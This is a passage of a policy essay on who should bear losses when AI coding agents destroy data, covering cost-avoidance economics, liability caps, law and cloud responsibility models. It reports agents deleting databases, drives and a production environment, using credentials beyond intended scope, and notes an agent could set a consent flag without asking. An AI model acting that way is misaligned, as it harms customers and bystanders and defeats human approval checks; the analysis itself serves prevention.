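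Any cost comparison has to count all of these accidents. Calabresi and Hirschoff explain that if a $100 safety device prevents ten equally serious accidents, avoiding each one costs $10. The table above counts only the losses at one hosting company, so it understates the benefit of the harness checks. If other hosting companies were just like it, the checks would need to cover four companies to pay for themselves if none had a recovery period, and 34 if all did.

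Each hosting company has to build its own recovery period, so with 20 companies the total cost would exceed the $2 million for harness checks. The recovery periods would still be the better investment, since they would avert $18 million of losses a year, compared with $12 million for the checks. But agents use many services and do some harm that no service can undo, so the checks are probably worth having as well.

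A collection of real incidents gives some idea of what each fix could reach. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report from the data-security vendor Cyera, counted 188 publicly reported incidents between September 2023 and May 2026 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any attacker. They put 137 incidents in a category for real-world damage, which they break down as follows:

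| Type of damage | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or destroyed code | 65 |
| Disrupted services or physical operations | 30 |
| False or silently corrupted records | 23 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

The other categories are poor access control or bypassed safeguards, with 59 incidents, and exposed data, with 22. The three categories add up to 218, not 188, so some incidents probably appear more than once.

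Deletions are the largest group, which supports the case for recovery periods. But the group includes both databases and cloud resources and files on people's own computers, and Halamish and Tokarev don't say how many there were of each. One user reported that Claude Code had deleted large parts of a Windows drive while left unattended for about 40 minutes, and no hosting company could have restored those files.

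The financial losses include three bills of $47,000 each from agents stuck in loops. A service that charges for each request could prevent such bills with a spending cap, whichever harness its customers use. Silent corruption is harder for a service to handle, because a 48-hour recovery period is little help if nobody notices the problem for a month.

These counts are rough. Cyera sells protection against such incidents, and it sorted the cases with an AI model before its researchers reviewed them. It wrote that some data in the PocketOS deletion was permanently lost, a month after Railway had reported recovering it. We also can't calculate the probability that the Hand test requires from these counts, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link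 to the spread of coding agents in companies.

### Applying the rule to AI agents

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that the developer of an AI agent is generally the "least cost avoider", or cheapest cost avoider. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost over all their customers through the price. Outsiders have trouble finding or fixing defects in such opaque systems. Herbosch makes an exception for users who understand the risk, such as a doctor who knows a tool's error rate and relies on the tool anyway.

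This is a good argument for choosing the developer over an uninformed user, but Herbosch doesn't compare the developer with a service. In examples such as self-driving cars and diagnostic tools, usually no other company could undo the mistake. When an agent deletes a volume, the service that hosts it could undo the deletion, perhaps for very little money.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) does include the service, which it calls the host platform. It proposes assigning responsibility to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the authorised scope, and the account holder for knowingly overriding required warnings. The platform would be responsible for careless authentication or interface security, and for refusing valid credentials. The paper doesn't list a duty to make deletions recoverable, but its principle would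 support one wherever the costs are similar to those in the example.

IMDA's working group disagreed about how much to expect of model developers. Some members thought developers should deal only with general risks, because they can't anticipate every use of a model. Others thought developers should do more, because they have the most control over their models. The group's paper lists access controls and rate limits among the things a tool provider controls. In its hypothetical case, however, an agent breaks into a cloud provider's servers, and the group treats the provider mainly as a victim. A service that carries out a valid request has far more control than a provider whose servers are broken into.

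*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects to tracing responsibility to only one link in the chain. It draws on the philosopher Bruno Latour's discussion of guns and the people who fire them to argue that an action belongs to a whole association of people and things, and that "responsibility has to be traced through all of it," including the people whose judgment shaped the model. This may well be the right account of moral responsibility, but it has a drawback as a way to prevent accidents, because a company that shares responsibility with hundreds of other contributors has little reason to spend $100,000 on a recovery period.

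Basing the duty on blame has another problem. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that the companies behind an agent could point to its autonomy to escape liability. That excuse wouldn't work under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, because the cheapest cost avoider pays even if it did nothing wrong.

A more basic objection is that nobody can reliably identify the cheapest cost avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarizes Rizzo's argument that efficiency is an impossible goal for accident law because technology changes and social cost has no objective measure. Rizzo prefers strict liability because it is more certain. Under it, people pay for the harm they cause without a court having to weigh social costs.

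Costs change. Auto-review's code is published, so the next agent builder may not need to spend $200,000 on checks. If better models reduced the 20 mistakes a year to 2, a new recovery period would avert only $90,000 in losses in its first year, less than it costs to build. An existing one would still be well worth the $4,800 a year it costs to run. But the rule doesn't always require precise numbers. In the example, the recovery period costs 12 cents per dollar of loss averted and the next cheapest measure costs $3.33, so even large errors in the estimates wouldn't change which is cheapest.

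### When several parties have to act

Looking for a single cheapest cost avoider makes most sense when one party's precaution is enough. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the example of two bystanders on opposite sides of a river in which someone is drowning, where only one bystander needs to jump in. The paper calls this *alternative care* and distinguishes it from *joint care*, in which each party's precaution makes the other's more useful.

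A recovery period and a separate backup are mostly alternatives, since either can restore a deleted disk. Narrow tokens work only if the service offers them and the customer chooses them. Similarly, a list of what a deletion would destroy helps only if the service produces it and the harness uses it. If the law put the whole duty on one party in the last two cases, the other would have little reason to do its part.

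*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues, drawing on Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to do too little to prevent it. According to the book, this already happens with agents, because a person who approves the last step is exposed to liability while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

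Even when one precaution is enough, the parties may not know which of them a court will hold liable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent builder and a service could each prevent $1 million of losses by spending $600,000, and each expects a 50% chance of being held liable. Either would have to spend $600,000 to avoid an expected liability of $500,000, so neither acts and the $1 million is lost. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this the "tragedy of common safety."

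They show that regulation can solve this problem by fining a party that omits a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows. Neither party can then avoid the fine by relying on the other to act. But their analysis assumes an ideal regulator and sets aside problems such as industry influence. The regulator also has to know what to require. It could set a minimum recovery period fairly easily, but specifying which checks ten different harnesses should run would be much harder.

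The hosting company in the example wouldn't need the threat of a fine to build the recovery period. With a 50% chance of having to pay for the losses, it would save $450,000 a year on average by building it, far more than the $104,800 it costs. But if the company's contract with customers limits its liability for lost data to almost nothing, it saves almost nothing by preventing the loss.

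## Contracts, liability law and the incentives they create

Contracts that limit liability in this way are standard for online services. ConductAtlas, a company that tracks legal terms, found similar clauses on 285 of 352 platforms in its *Limitation of Liability Cap* record. Customers therefore bear most of the loss from an agent's mistake, even when another company could have prevented it more cheaply.

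### What the contracts leave to the customer

Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), last updated on January 29, makes large customers responsible for their own backups and excludes liability for lost data. For other losses, Railway owes at most what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Neither limit applies to fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence (an extreme lack of care). Railway promises commercially reasonable safeguards against accidental changes to customers' data. But if it breaks that promise and doesn't correct the problem or offer an acceptable plan within 30 days, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract. The *Terms of Service* for Railway's other customers also cap damages.

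Anysphere, the company behind Cursor (now renamed Grok Build), has a clause specifically for agents. Under its *Master Services Agreement*, a business that lets the software run code without review is "assuming all risks", including data loss. Anysphere only has to label the feature clearly. It also warrants that the software will work substantially as documented. A customer whose agent deleted something in a mode advertised as read-only could rely on this warranty, but couldn't claim for the lost data. The agreement's cap on damages doesn't apply in cases of gross negligence, but its exclusion of lost data apparently still does.

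Anysphere's *Terms of Service* treat individuals similarly. The terms are undated, but ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026) reports the same text on September 4 and October 21. According to Schneider's *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (2025), the warning that users bear all risks of Cursor's suggestions dates from an update in June 2025, ten months before the PocketOS deletion.

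OpenAI and Anthropic, which both develop models and build agents, also make the user responsible. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for the actions agents take, the content they share and the purchases they make, and require users to provide "oversight appropriate to the task". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) exclude damages for lost data. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) hold users responsible for all of Claude's actions and warn that these may not "operate as you intended." These terms apply to Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans.

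Under the *Terms of Service* of Vercel, another cloud host, customers who give another company's agent access to their account agree to be "legally bound by the actions taken on your behalf". Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (June 2026) says the company made this change because it can't determine afterwards which actions a customer knew about. It adds that customers control how much access they grant, but this is only partly true, since they have to choose from the permissions Vercel offers.

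| Agreement | Date | Most the company owes | Lost data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, enterprise | January 2026 | 12 months' payments | Excluded |
| Vercel | Revised June 2026 | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Excluded |
| Anysphere, business | None shown | 12 months' fees | Excluded |
| Anysphere, individual | Current in October 2026 | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | User's risk when code runs automatically |
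| OpenAI, business | Apparently May 2025 | 12 months' payments | Not specifically excluded |
| OpenAI, individual | January 2026 | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Excluded |
| Anthropic, business | Recorded May 2026 | 12 months' fees | Excluded |
| Anthropic, individual | October 2025 | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | All damages excluded where the law allows |

OpenAI may have replaced the business agreement in the table since 2025. For features still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the cap to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is *less*.

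These limits greatly weaken the incentive to prevent losses. In the earlier example, a hosting company's customers lose $1 million a year to 20 mistaken deletions, and a recovery period would avert 90% of that for $104,800 in the first year. Suppose each customer pays the company $1,200 a year. Even if the contract covered lost data, a 12-month cap would limit the company's liability to

20 × $1,200 = $24,000 a year.

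The recovery period would save the company only $21,600 of this, so that saving alone wouldn't justify building it. If the contract excludes all liability for lost data, the company would save nothing.

Liability caps are useful because a host that charges $100 a month usually doesn't know whether a disk holds test files or the records of a million-dollar business. If it had to cover every loss in full, it would raise its prices, and customers with less valuable data would in effect insure those with more valuable data. This is a good reason to limit hosts' liability, but a weaker one when the host could have prevented the loss for about a dollar per customer.

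### Undoing an error under US law

Some laws limit which risks companies can shift to their customers. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every US state except New York has adopted. Section 10 covers mistakes people make when dealing with an "electronic agent", a term that in 1999 meant any program that acts without human review, such as an online shop's ordering system.

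Suppose someone types 100 instead of 10 when ordering office chairs. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* lets the buyer undo the order if the shop's system "did not provide an opportunity for the prevention or correction of the error". The buyer must promptly report the mistake, as the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 10, §9410. Effect of Change or Error* also requires. The buyer must also take reasonable steps to return the chairs, and can't have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right by contract, but it can avoid the problem by showing a page that asks the buyer to confirm the order.

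The law thus gives the company that designs the ordering system a reason to include a cheap safeguard. But it probably doesn't help a buyer whose own AI agent orders 100 chairs by mistake, because the right covers an error "made by the individual". Under Vercel's terms, customers agree that their AI tools are electronic agents under the Act, which makes this harder to dispute. When two programs deal with each other, the parties usually have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is less predictable.

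Section 10 also has a rule that applies only when the parties have agreed on a check. If a host and a customer agree to confirm large deletions with a code, and the host skips a check that would have caught an error, the customer can avoid the effect of the mistaken request. The rule could apply to a company's agent as well as to an individual. However, cancelling the legal effect of a request doesn't restore an erased disk, so the Act is more useful for purchases than for deletions or emails.

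### Lost data under the new EU directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, bars companies from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. Manufacturers have to pay for damage caused by a defective product even if they weren't careless. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

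The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. It excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The maker of a defective component is liable too, so someone harmed by a coding agent could bring a claim against both the agent builder and the model developer.

The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data, but only for natural persons who make no professional use of the data. PocketOS's database and the office manager's archive-2 would therefore fall outside it. A person whose agent erased their family photos might have a claim.

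That person would still have to show that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts can presume a defect in some cases, such as when the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose. The outcome of a claim against the service would be harder to predict. The directive covers cloud software but not services as such, and a court would have to decide whether people are entitled to expect an API to keep deleted data for a while.

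The directive does reward companies that make data recoverable. Its explanatory recitals note that losing data doesn't automatically cause a material loss if the person can get it back at no cost, for example from a backup. A recovery period would therefore reduce the number of successful claims as well as the harm.

### "The AI did it" in California

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. This covers the model developer, the agent builder and the customer. A service that only receives an agent's request may not have "used" the AI, but it has little need for this defence.

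The law doesn't specify which of them should pay. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can present evidence of someone else's fault. After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the agent builder couldn't argue in its defense that the model acted on its own, but it could still point to the host's broad tokens and the customer's missing backups.

AB 316 also doesn't remove the caps on liability. Its effect on customers may depend on which state's law applies. Railway, Vercel and OpenAI choose California law in their agreements, but Anysphere chooses Texas law in its business agreement, even for claims outside contract law, so an Anysphere customer might be unable to rely on AB 316. That choice wouldn't bind a third party who never signed the agreement.

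### Who paid for cash-machine fraud

The best historical evidence that liability affects security comes from cash machines. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), by the security engineer Ross Anderson, examines how they failed, and his *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) compares how countries assigned the burden of proof. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money unless it could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible.

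American banks had to pay for their failures, but they suffered less fraud than British banks and spent less on security, using the money more effectively. Anderson's explanation was that British bank staff knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became careless.

In one Scottish case, a maintenance engineer fitted a cash machine with a small computer that recorded customers' account numbers and PINs, then made counterfeit cards and emptied their accounts. The bank assumed that its system was sound and dismissed customers' complaints, discarding the evidence that would have exposed the theft.

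This comparison can't show how much of the difference liability caused. It covers only a few countries, their banks differed in other ways, and nobody assigned the rules at random. Fraud figures also depend on which complaints banks accept, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because rejecting complaints should have made British fraud look lower.

Agents also differ from cash machines in who has control. A bank controlled the cards, machines and records, while the customer could do little beyond protecting a card and a PIN. With agents, several companies share control, and the customer may have much more of it. PocketOS, for example, could have kept a separate backup. Thieves also look for banks with weak security, whereas an agent that makes a mistake isn't looking for a careless host.

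The evidence supports the claim that companies learn less from failures when they can blame the customer without investigating. This is relevant to agents because the builder and the service hold many of the logs that the customer would need to prove what happened. The evidence doesn't show that hosts or agent builders should bear the whole loss.

American law also left customers with some responsibility. Under the federal rules for electronic payments, customers lose at most $50 if they report a lost card within two business days of noticing it is gone, but they can lose more if they wait. A similar rule for agents could leave customers with a small share of the loss and a reason to report it quickly, while the company that controls the system bears most of the rest.

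### What each party gains from taking the risk

Agent builders sell autonomy, so they have a reason to limit approval prompts. Each prompt interrupts the user, usually over a harmless command, and a competitor with fewer prompts will seem faster. The contracts strengthen this incentive, because a builder can charge for a feature that runs code automatically while its customers bear the risk. Builders still want to avoid publicised disasters, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic have invested in automated reviewers. Model developers face a similar temptation to make their models more persistent.

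Services sell speed and reliability. If a host suddenly requires confirmation for every deletion, scripts belonging to thousands of customers may stop working that day, and those customers will complain immediately. Only a few customers will benefit, by avoiding a loss months later, and they may never realise it. A recovery period is easier to introduce because existing requests still work. Narrow tokens take more work because the host has to decide which operations each permission covers and keep the list up to date.

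Customers choose broad access tokens because they work the first time, whereas narrow ones may fail halfway through a task. The person who chooses often isn't the one who would bear the loss. An office manager saves an afternoon by giving an agent full access to the firm's cloud account, but the owner and clients would bear most of the loss if the agent deleted an archive. Even an employee who understands the risk may take it, especially if a deadline is close.

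### Losses that reach third parties

The rental businesses that used PocketOS and the customers collecting cars from them had no say in which token the agent could reach or where PocketOS kept its backups, so their losses were an externality of other people's decisions.

Suppose a software company has a 2% chance each year of losing its database, which would cost the company $50,000 and its customers $150,000. A separate backup that would prevent the loss costs $2,000 a year. These figures are invented.

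- The company's own expected loss is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000 a year, so it doesn't buy the backup.
- The total expected loss is 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000 a year, so the backup is worth twice its price.

The company will take more care if it expects its customers to leave or sue after an outage. But its own contract may cap what it owes them, just as the host's contract caps what the host owes the company. Each contract in the chain can pass the loss further from the people who could have prevented it.

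In principle, third parties can sue the host or the agent builder directly, because liability caps in a contract they never signed don't bind them. But American and British courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses that a company carelessly caused to strangers. A lawsuit would also cost more than most people lost when their rental car wasn't ready.

Even a successful claim may not cost the company much, because many of these contracts contain an *indemnity*, a promise by the customer to cover the company's losses from other people's claims. Railway's enterprise customers must cover claims that result from their own negligence. OpenAI's terms require businesses to cover third-party claims arising from their use of its services, and Anthropic's consumer terms extend the duty to claims arising from Claude's actions. A model developer that loses to a third party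 might therefore recover the money from its customer, where the law allows it.

### Does reputation already do the job?

The opposing argument is that companies don't need legal pressure because customers punish them for losing data. In the hosting example, suppose a widely read complaint drives away one in every 1,000 customers. The company would lose

100 × $1,200 = $120,000 a year,

which is more than the recovery period costs to build. By contrast, a deletion that nobody else hears about might cost it a single customer and $1,200.

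Companies' behaviour after recent incidents fits this argument well. Within a week of the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its recovery period to cover API deletions. It also recovered the database, even though at least its enterprise agreement disclaims responsibility for lost data. OpenAI responded to the GPT-5.6 file deletions within days and changed Codex and the model the following month. No court had ordered either company to act, and regulation would almost certainly have been slower.

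But both companies acted after the damage. Railway had left the API without a recovery period for about eight months, and it didn't add one after antjanlaban's loss shortly before the PocketOS deletion. The most obvious difference between the two incidents is that Crane's post drew enormous attention. Railway may have had a fix planned, but the timing suggests that publicity mattered.

Reputation also works better for some safeguards than for others. Customers can easily understand a promise to keep deleted volumes for 48 hours, and Railway had already built most of what this required. The scope of a token is harder to explain and to change, and four months after the deletion Railway still didn't offer a read-only token.

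## Shared responsibility in cloud computing as a precedent

Cloud companies divided duties with their customers long before AI agents began using their services. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) is responsible for security "of" the cloud, and customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud. This means AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services, while customers protect what they put on those services.

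### How the division depends on the product

The customer's share of responsibility depends on what it buys. A company that rents a virtual machine from AWS gets something close to an empty computer, so it has to update the operating system, maintain its programs and configure the firewall. If it uses S3, AWS's file storage service, AWS runs the operating system and the storage software, while the company manages its data and decides who can access it. A company that buys finished software, such as an email service, has even less to do. But according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, customers are always responsible for their data, their identities (the accounts that can log in) and their configurations.

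| Task | Rented machine | Storage service | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Update the operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Maintain the program people use | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Manage the data and who can access it | Customer | Customer | Customer |

This division mostly assigns responsibility for each part of the system to whoever controls it. Only AWS can fix a flaw in its storage software, for example, and one fix works for every customer.

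The bottom row covers most agent accidents. If the office manager's agent deletes archive-2 with a valid token, the cloud company's infrastructure has worked as designed and the customer granted the permission. The loss is therefore the customer's responsibility, as PocketOS's would have been. However, AWS wrote its division of responsibility for security and compliance, and doesn't discuss accidental deletion there.

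### Public S3 buckets

S3 stores files in containers called buckets, and for years companies kept exposing theirs to the internet. In June 2017, the security firm UpGuard reported that a contractor for the Republican Party had left personal data on about 198 million American voters in a bucket that anyone could read.

Under AWS's division of responsibility, such leaks were the customer's fault. Buckets "are and always have been private by default" (AWS, 2022), so someone on the customer's side must have opened them. Another version of AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* even groups S3 with rented machines, leaving customers responsible for "all of the necessary security configuration and management tasks."

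AWS still made it harder to expose a bucket by mistake. In 2018 it introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any permission that would make a bucket public. The setting was on by default for buckets created on AWS's website, but not for those created through the API. In April 2023 AWS began turning it on for every new bucket, and by April 28 it had applied the change in all its regions (AWS, 2023).

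For more than four years, people using the website had a protection that scripts did not. Railway's 48-hour recovery period later had the same gap.

The written division of duties barely changed. AWS still makes customers responsible for permissions, and a company that exposes its files today is as much at fault as it would have been in 2017. But the company now has to switch off a protection first, so one careless permission on a new bucket no longer exposes its files. A provider's defaults can therefore determine how often customers fail at a duty that is formally theirs.

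AWS's default block on public access has limits. AWS didn't apply it to existing buckets, so those that were already public stayed public. Customers can also turn it off, and so can an agent with the right permission. The default was easy to choose because few customers want strangers to read their files. A recovery period for deletions will annoy more customers, because many want their deletions to take effect.

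Google Cloud calls its alternative "shared fate". Google argues that strictly dividing responsibilities can leave customers alone with work they don't know how to do. It therefore promises to help with customers' responsibilities too, through secure default settings, tested configurations to copy and a way to get insurance against cyberattacks. The S3 change fits this idea better than it fits AWS's own division of responsibility. The name "shared fate" is an overstatement, however, because liability caps normally prevent a provider from sharing its customers' losses.

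### Published divisions for AI agents

Several companies and industry groups have extended these divisions to AI. Microsoft divides an AI product into the platform that runs the model, the application built on that platform, and people's use of the application. It generally gives each security task to whoever performs the work. For example, the application's safety system should inspect what passes between the model and its plugins.

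That scheme doesn't mention agents, but Microsoft's slides place agents in the application layer and list tool misuse among the risks there. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) acknowledges that agents use tools in sequence "while no single human explicitly approves each step." It warns that an agent may modify data beyond its intended permissions if nobody has configured the controls properly. The customer is usually responsible for configuring those controls.

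AWS gives customers even more to do. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four levels of autonomy:

- The agent can look up free times in a calendar but can't book anything.
- It can prepare a meeting invitation, but a person has to approve it.
- It can book the meeting without further approval once a person has asked for one.
- It can notice in someone's notes that a meeting is needed and arrange it unprompted.

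As an agent becomes more autonomous, AWS wants the organisation using it to monitor it more closely and add ways to shut it off. The organisation also has to provide "rollback and compensation mechanisms" for work that spans several systems.

AWS advises customers who connect agents to their cloud accounts to assume that an agent "can do anything within its granted entitlements." This is prudent, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on which entitlements a service offers. AWS also advises customers to require human approval for high-consequence actions and to enforce permissions independently of the AI model.

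AWS takes on more responsibility when it builds the agent. For AWS Security Agent, which looks for weaknesses in customers' software, AWS counts the AI models and the testing agents as part of the cloud it must protect. This follows the pattern in the table, where the provider of finished software has most of the responsibility. However, protecting an agent from tampering is a narrower duty than being responsible for its mistakes.

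OpenAI draws a similar distinction in its guide for businesses. A company that runs an agent on its own systems manages the credentials and access controls itself. If a platform provider runs the agent, the provider keeps customers' data separate and protects any credentials it stores. In both cases, the company using the agent decides what the agent may access and when it needs approval. OpenAI also tells that company to define a recovery path for each kind of consequential action.

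In May, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a more detailed division of responsibility, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). It is meant to stop the parties from blaming each other after an incident, and its main principle is that each activity should have "exactly one accountable party". It divides the work among the model provider, the cloud or AI platform, the "agentic provider" that supplies software for running agents, the application developer, and the organisation that uses the result.

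Under CoSAI's division, the application developer limits which tools an agent can reach. The agentic provider supplies the permission system, and the organisation sets the business rules and monitors the agent's use of tools. The developer also builds a way for people to override the agent, and the organisation is accountable for the override policy. In CoSAI's example policy, an incident commander has about 10 seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation. Few organisations could react that fast, and even that would be too slow to stop a deletion that takes a single request.

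Accountability also shifts as agents become more independent. CoSAI holds the user or organisation accountable when a person initiates each action, and the developer when the agent works under approval or supervision. For the most independent agents, the developer and the agentic provider share accountability. The principle of exactly one accountable party therefore does not hold for these agents, where it would be most useful.

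| Publisher | Tool permissions | Approval or override | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| OpenAI | Customer grants them; a platform enforces those it manages | Customer | Customer |
| CoSAI | Developer sets boundaries; customer sets business rules | Developer builds the override; customer sets the policy | Nobody |

CoSAI's tables have no row for restoring what an agent has destroyed. The cloud provider in the tables is the company that hosts the AI, so they also have no column for an outside service, such as Railway, that carries out the agent's request.

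AWS and OpenAI assign recovery to the customer, who often can't provide it alone. A customer can keep backups and plan how to use them, but can't write a rollback mechanism for another company's API if that API erases data immediately. Anthropic comes closer to including the service provider when it lists tools as one of the four layers that need safeguards and warns that an overly permissive tool can expose even a well-trained model.

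The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model* (2026) extends an earlier framework that distributed 247 control objectives among five roles. It adds an "Agent Owner" with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions," which would give an injured third party someone to blame. But if PocketOS had been the Agent Owner, it would have been accountable for the deletion even though it could not add a recovery period to Railway's API.

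Most of these publishers have an interest in how responsibility is divided. Microsoft, AWS and OpenAI all sell AI products, and they assign much of the work to the buyer in their advice. Microsoft also recommends that organisations start with finished products such as its own Copilot, because this minimises the organisation's share of the responsibility. Buyers do have less responsibility for running a finished product, but an agent in it can still delete the wrong file in someone else's system.

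### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro agent

In a December 2025 outage, Amazon was the cloud provider, the agent builder and the customer. It makes Kiro, a coding agent, and its own engineers use it on AWS. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro change a system, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment." The interruption lasted 13 hours.

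Amazon rejected this account in a public statement and blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon did not say in the statement whether Kiro had deleted anything.

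The Financial Times reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the outage affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, because an agent can choose a drastic solution and also have more access than it should. According to The Stack, Amazon said the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon is right that those permissions would have been dangerous for anyone to have. But if the newspaper's sources are correct, "user error" doesn't explain why an agent would choose to delete an environment that customers were using. One senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable."

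Amazon also defended Kiro's defaults. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson saying that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" unless users configure it differently. The newspaper's sources said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention. If both are right, the engineers had either changed the default or approved the agent's action, and either would fit how people use other coding agents.

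Amazon went beyond correcting one engineer's settings and made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so a second person now has to agree. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that the review had not been mandatory before. The organisation has to impose such a check because an engineer in a hurry can't be relied on to add it.

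Amazon came closer to accepting this after further outages in early 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that only one of those incidents had involved AI and that the cause was unrelated to AI. It said its own systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have." Internal documents had originally cited AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about them.

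Amazon was the user, the agent builder and the service, so it bore the losses whichever role it blamed and had good reason to fix the cause. It also had access to all the logs and could change the permissions, the agent and the review process without negotiating with anyone. When three separate companies fill those roles, the agent builder and the service can blame the user without changing anything themselves.

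### Duties between companies with no contract

A cloud provider and its customer can divide responsibilities in their contract. An agent's action can involve four companies, some of which have no agreement with each other. PocketOS was a customer of both Railway and Cursor, but that did not entitle Railway to make Cursor ask before deleting a volume, or Cursor to make Railway keep a deleted volume for 48 hours. PocketOS could have asked each of them for better safeguards, though a small customer can rarely change a standard contract.

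Cloud companies also divide duties by layer, which works well when a failure occurs within one layer. If an attacker exploits an outdated operating system, the table shows who should have updated it. SiliconANGLE argues that agents are different because they distribute authority "across a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers," and that the industry needs to share accountability for the resulting decisions and actions. The mistake at PocketOS came from combining a task, a token and a volume that didn't belong together, and no single layer contained all three.

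CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to regulation, contracts and internal policy, and advises organisations to write its division of responsibilities into their agreements with vendors. This could help a large company that negotiates with its agent builder and its cloud provider at the same time. It would do little for the people waiting to collect their rental cars, who were not party to any of those agreements.

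## What it costs a service to treat agents and people differently

A hosting company that has no agreement with an agent's builder can still set its own rules for the agent's requests. It can apply one rule to every caller, as Railway did when it gave API deletions the same 48-hour window as dashboard deletions. Or it can be stricter with agents, for example by letting the office manager delete archive-2 with a click but holding the same request from the manager's agent until a person approves it. To be stricter with agents, the company has to know whether the manager or the agent sent the request.

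### Why an agent looks like its user

A cloud company that receives the manager's token can't tell whether the manager or the agent sent it, and websites have the same problem. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that can shop for its user. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that the model typically runs on a company's servers and sends the browser instructions on what to click, but the browser sends every request from the user's computer. If the agent shares the user's logins, the post concludes, "it's basically the user."

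Browsers send a line of text, the user-agent string, that is supposed to name the software, but the browser's maker writes it and a site can't verify it. Chrome's string includes names associated with Firefox and Safari, because some sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise.

### Signals from the agent's surroundings

Software on the agent's own computer has more information for telling agents from people. Since version 6.15, released in August 2025, Prisma's command-line tool has checked which program started it. It recognises several popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, according to Prisma's announcement. When one of them tries to reset a database, the tool blocks the command. The agent must then explain the action, warn that it will destroy all data, establish whether the database is for development or production, and ask the user for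 explicit consent.

According to Prisma's documentation, after the user agrees, the agent sets an environment variable that records the consent, then reruns the command. The tool can't check the conversation, so an agent that never asked the user could also set the variable.

The check also misses agents that Prisma doesn't recognise and any agent that connects directly to the database. The documentation describes it only for the reset command, but the agent that emptied 22 tables in July 2026 ran "migrate diff". Still, the check doesn't burden people who type the command themselves, and it should stop an agent that follows instructions but doesn't understand what a reset does.

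### Tokens that name the agent

A service can read the caller's identity from the token if the agent has its own token or one that names both the agent and its user. An agent can't easily forge such a token, but it can use a different one, as the agent at PocketOS did. A special token for agents would have changed nothing there unless PocketOS had also kept the old token out of the agent's reach.

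Adoption is uneven. Authorization is optional in MCP, and Railway still accepts its broadest tokens alongside its browser login for agents. The approach also requires both sides to cooperate, but Comet works on shops that never agreed to deal with it and have no reason to issue it a token.

### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets websites verify who operates an automated visitor. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. The operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. Its agent signs each request with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature.

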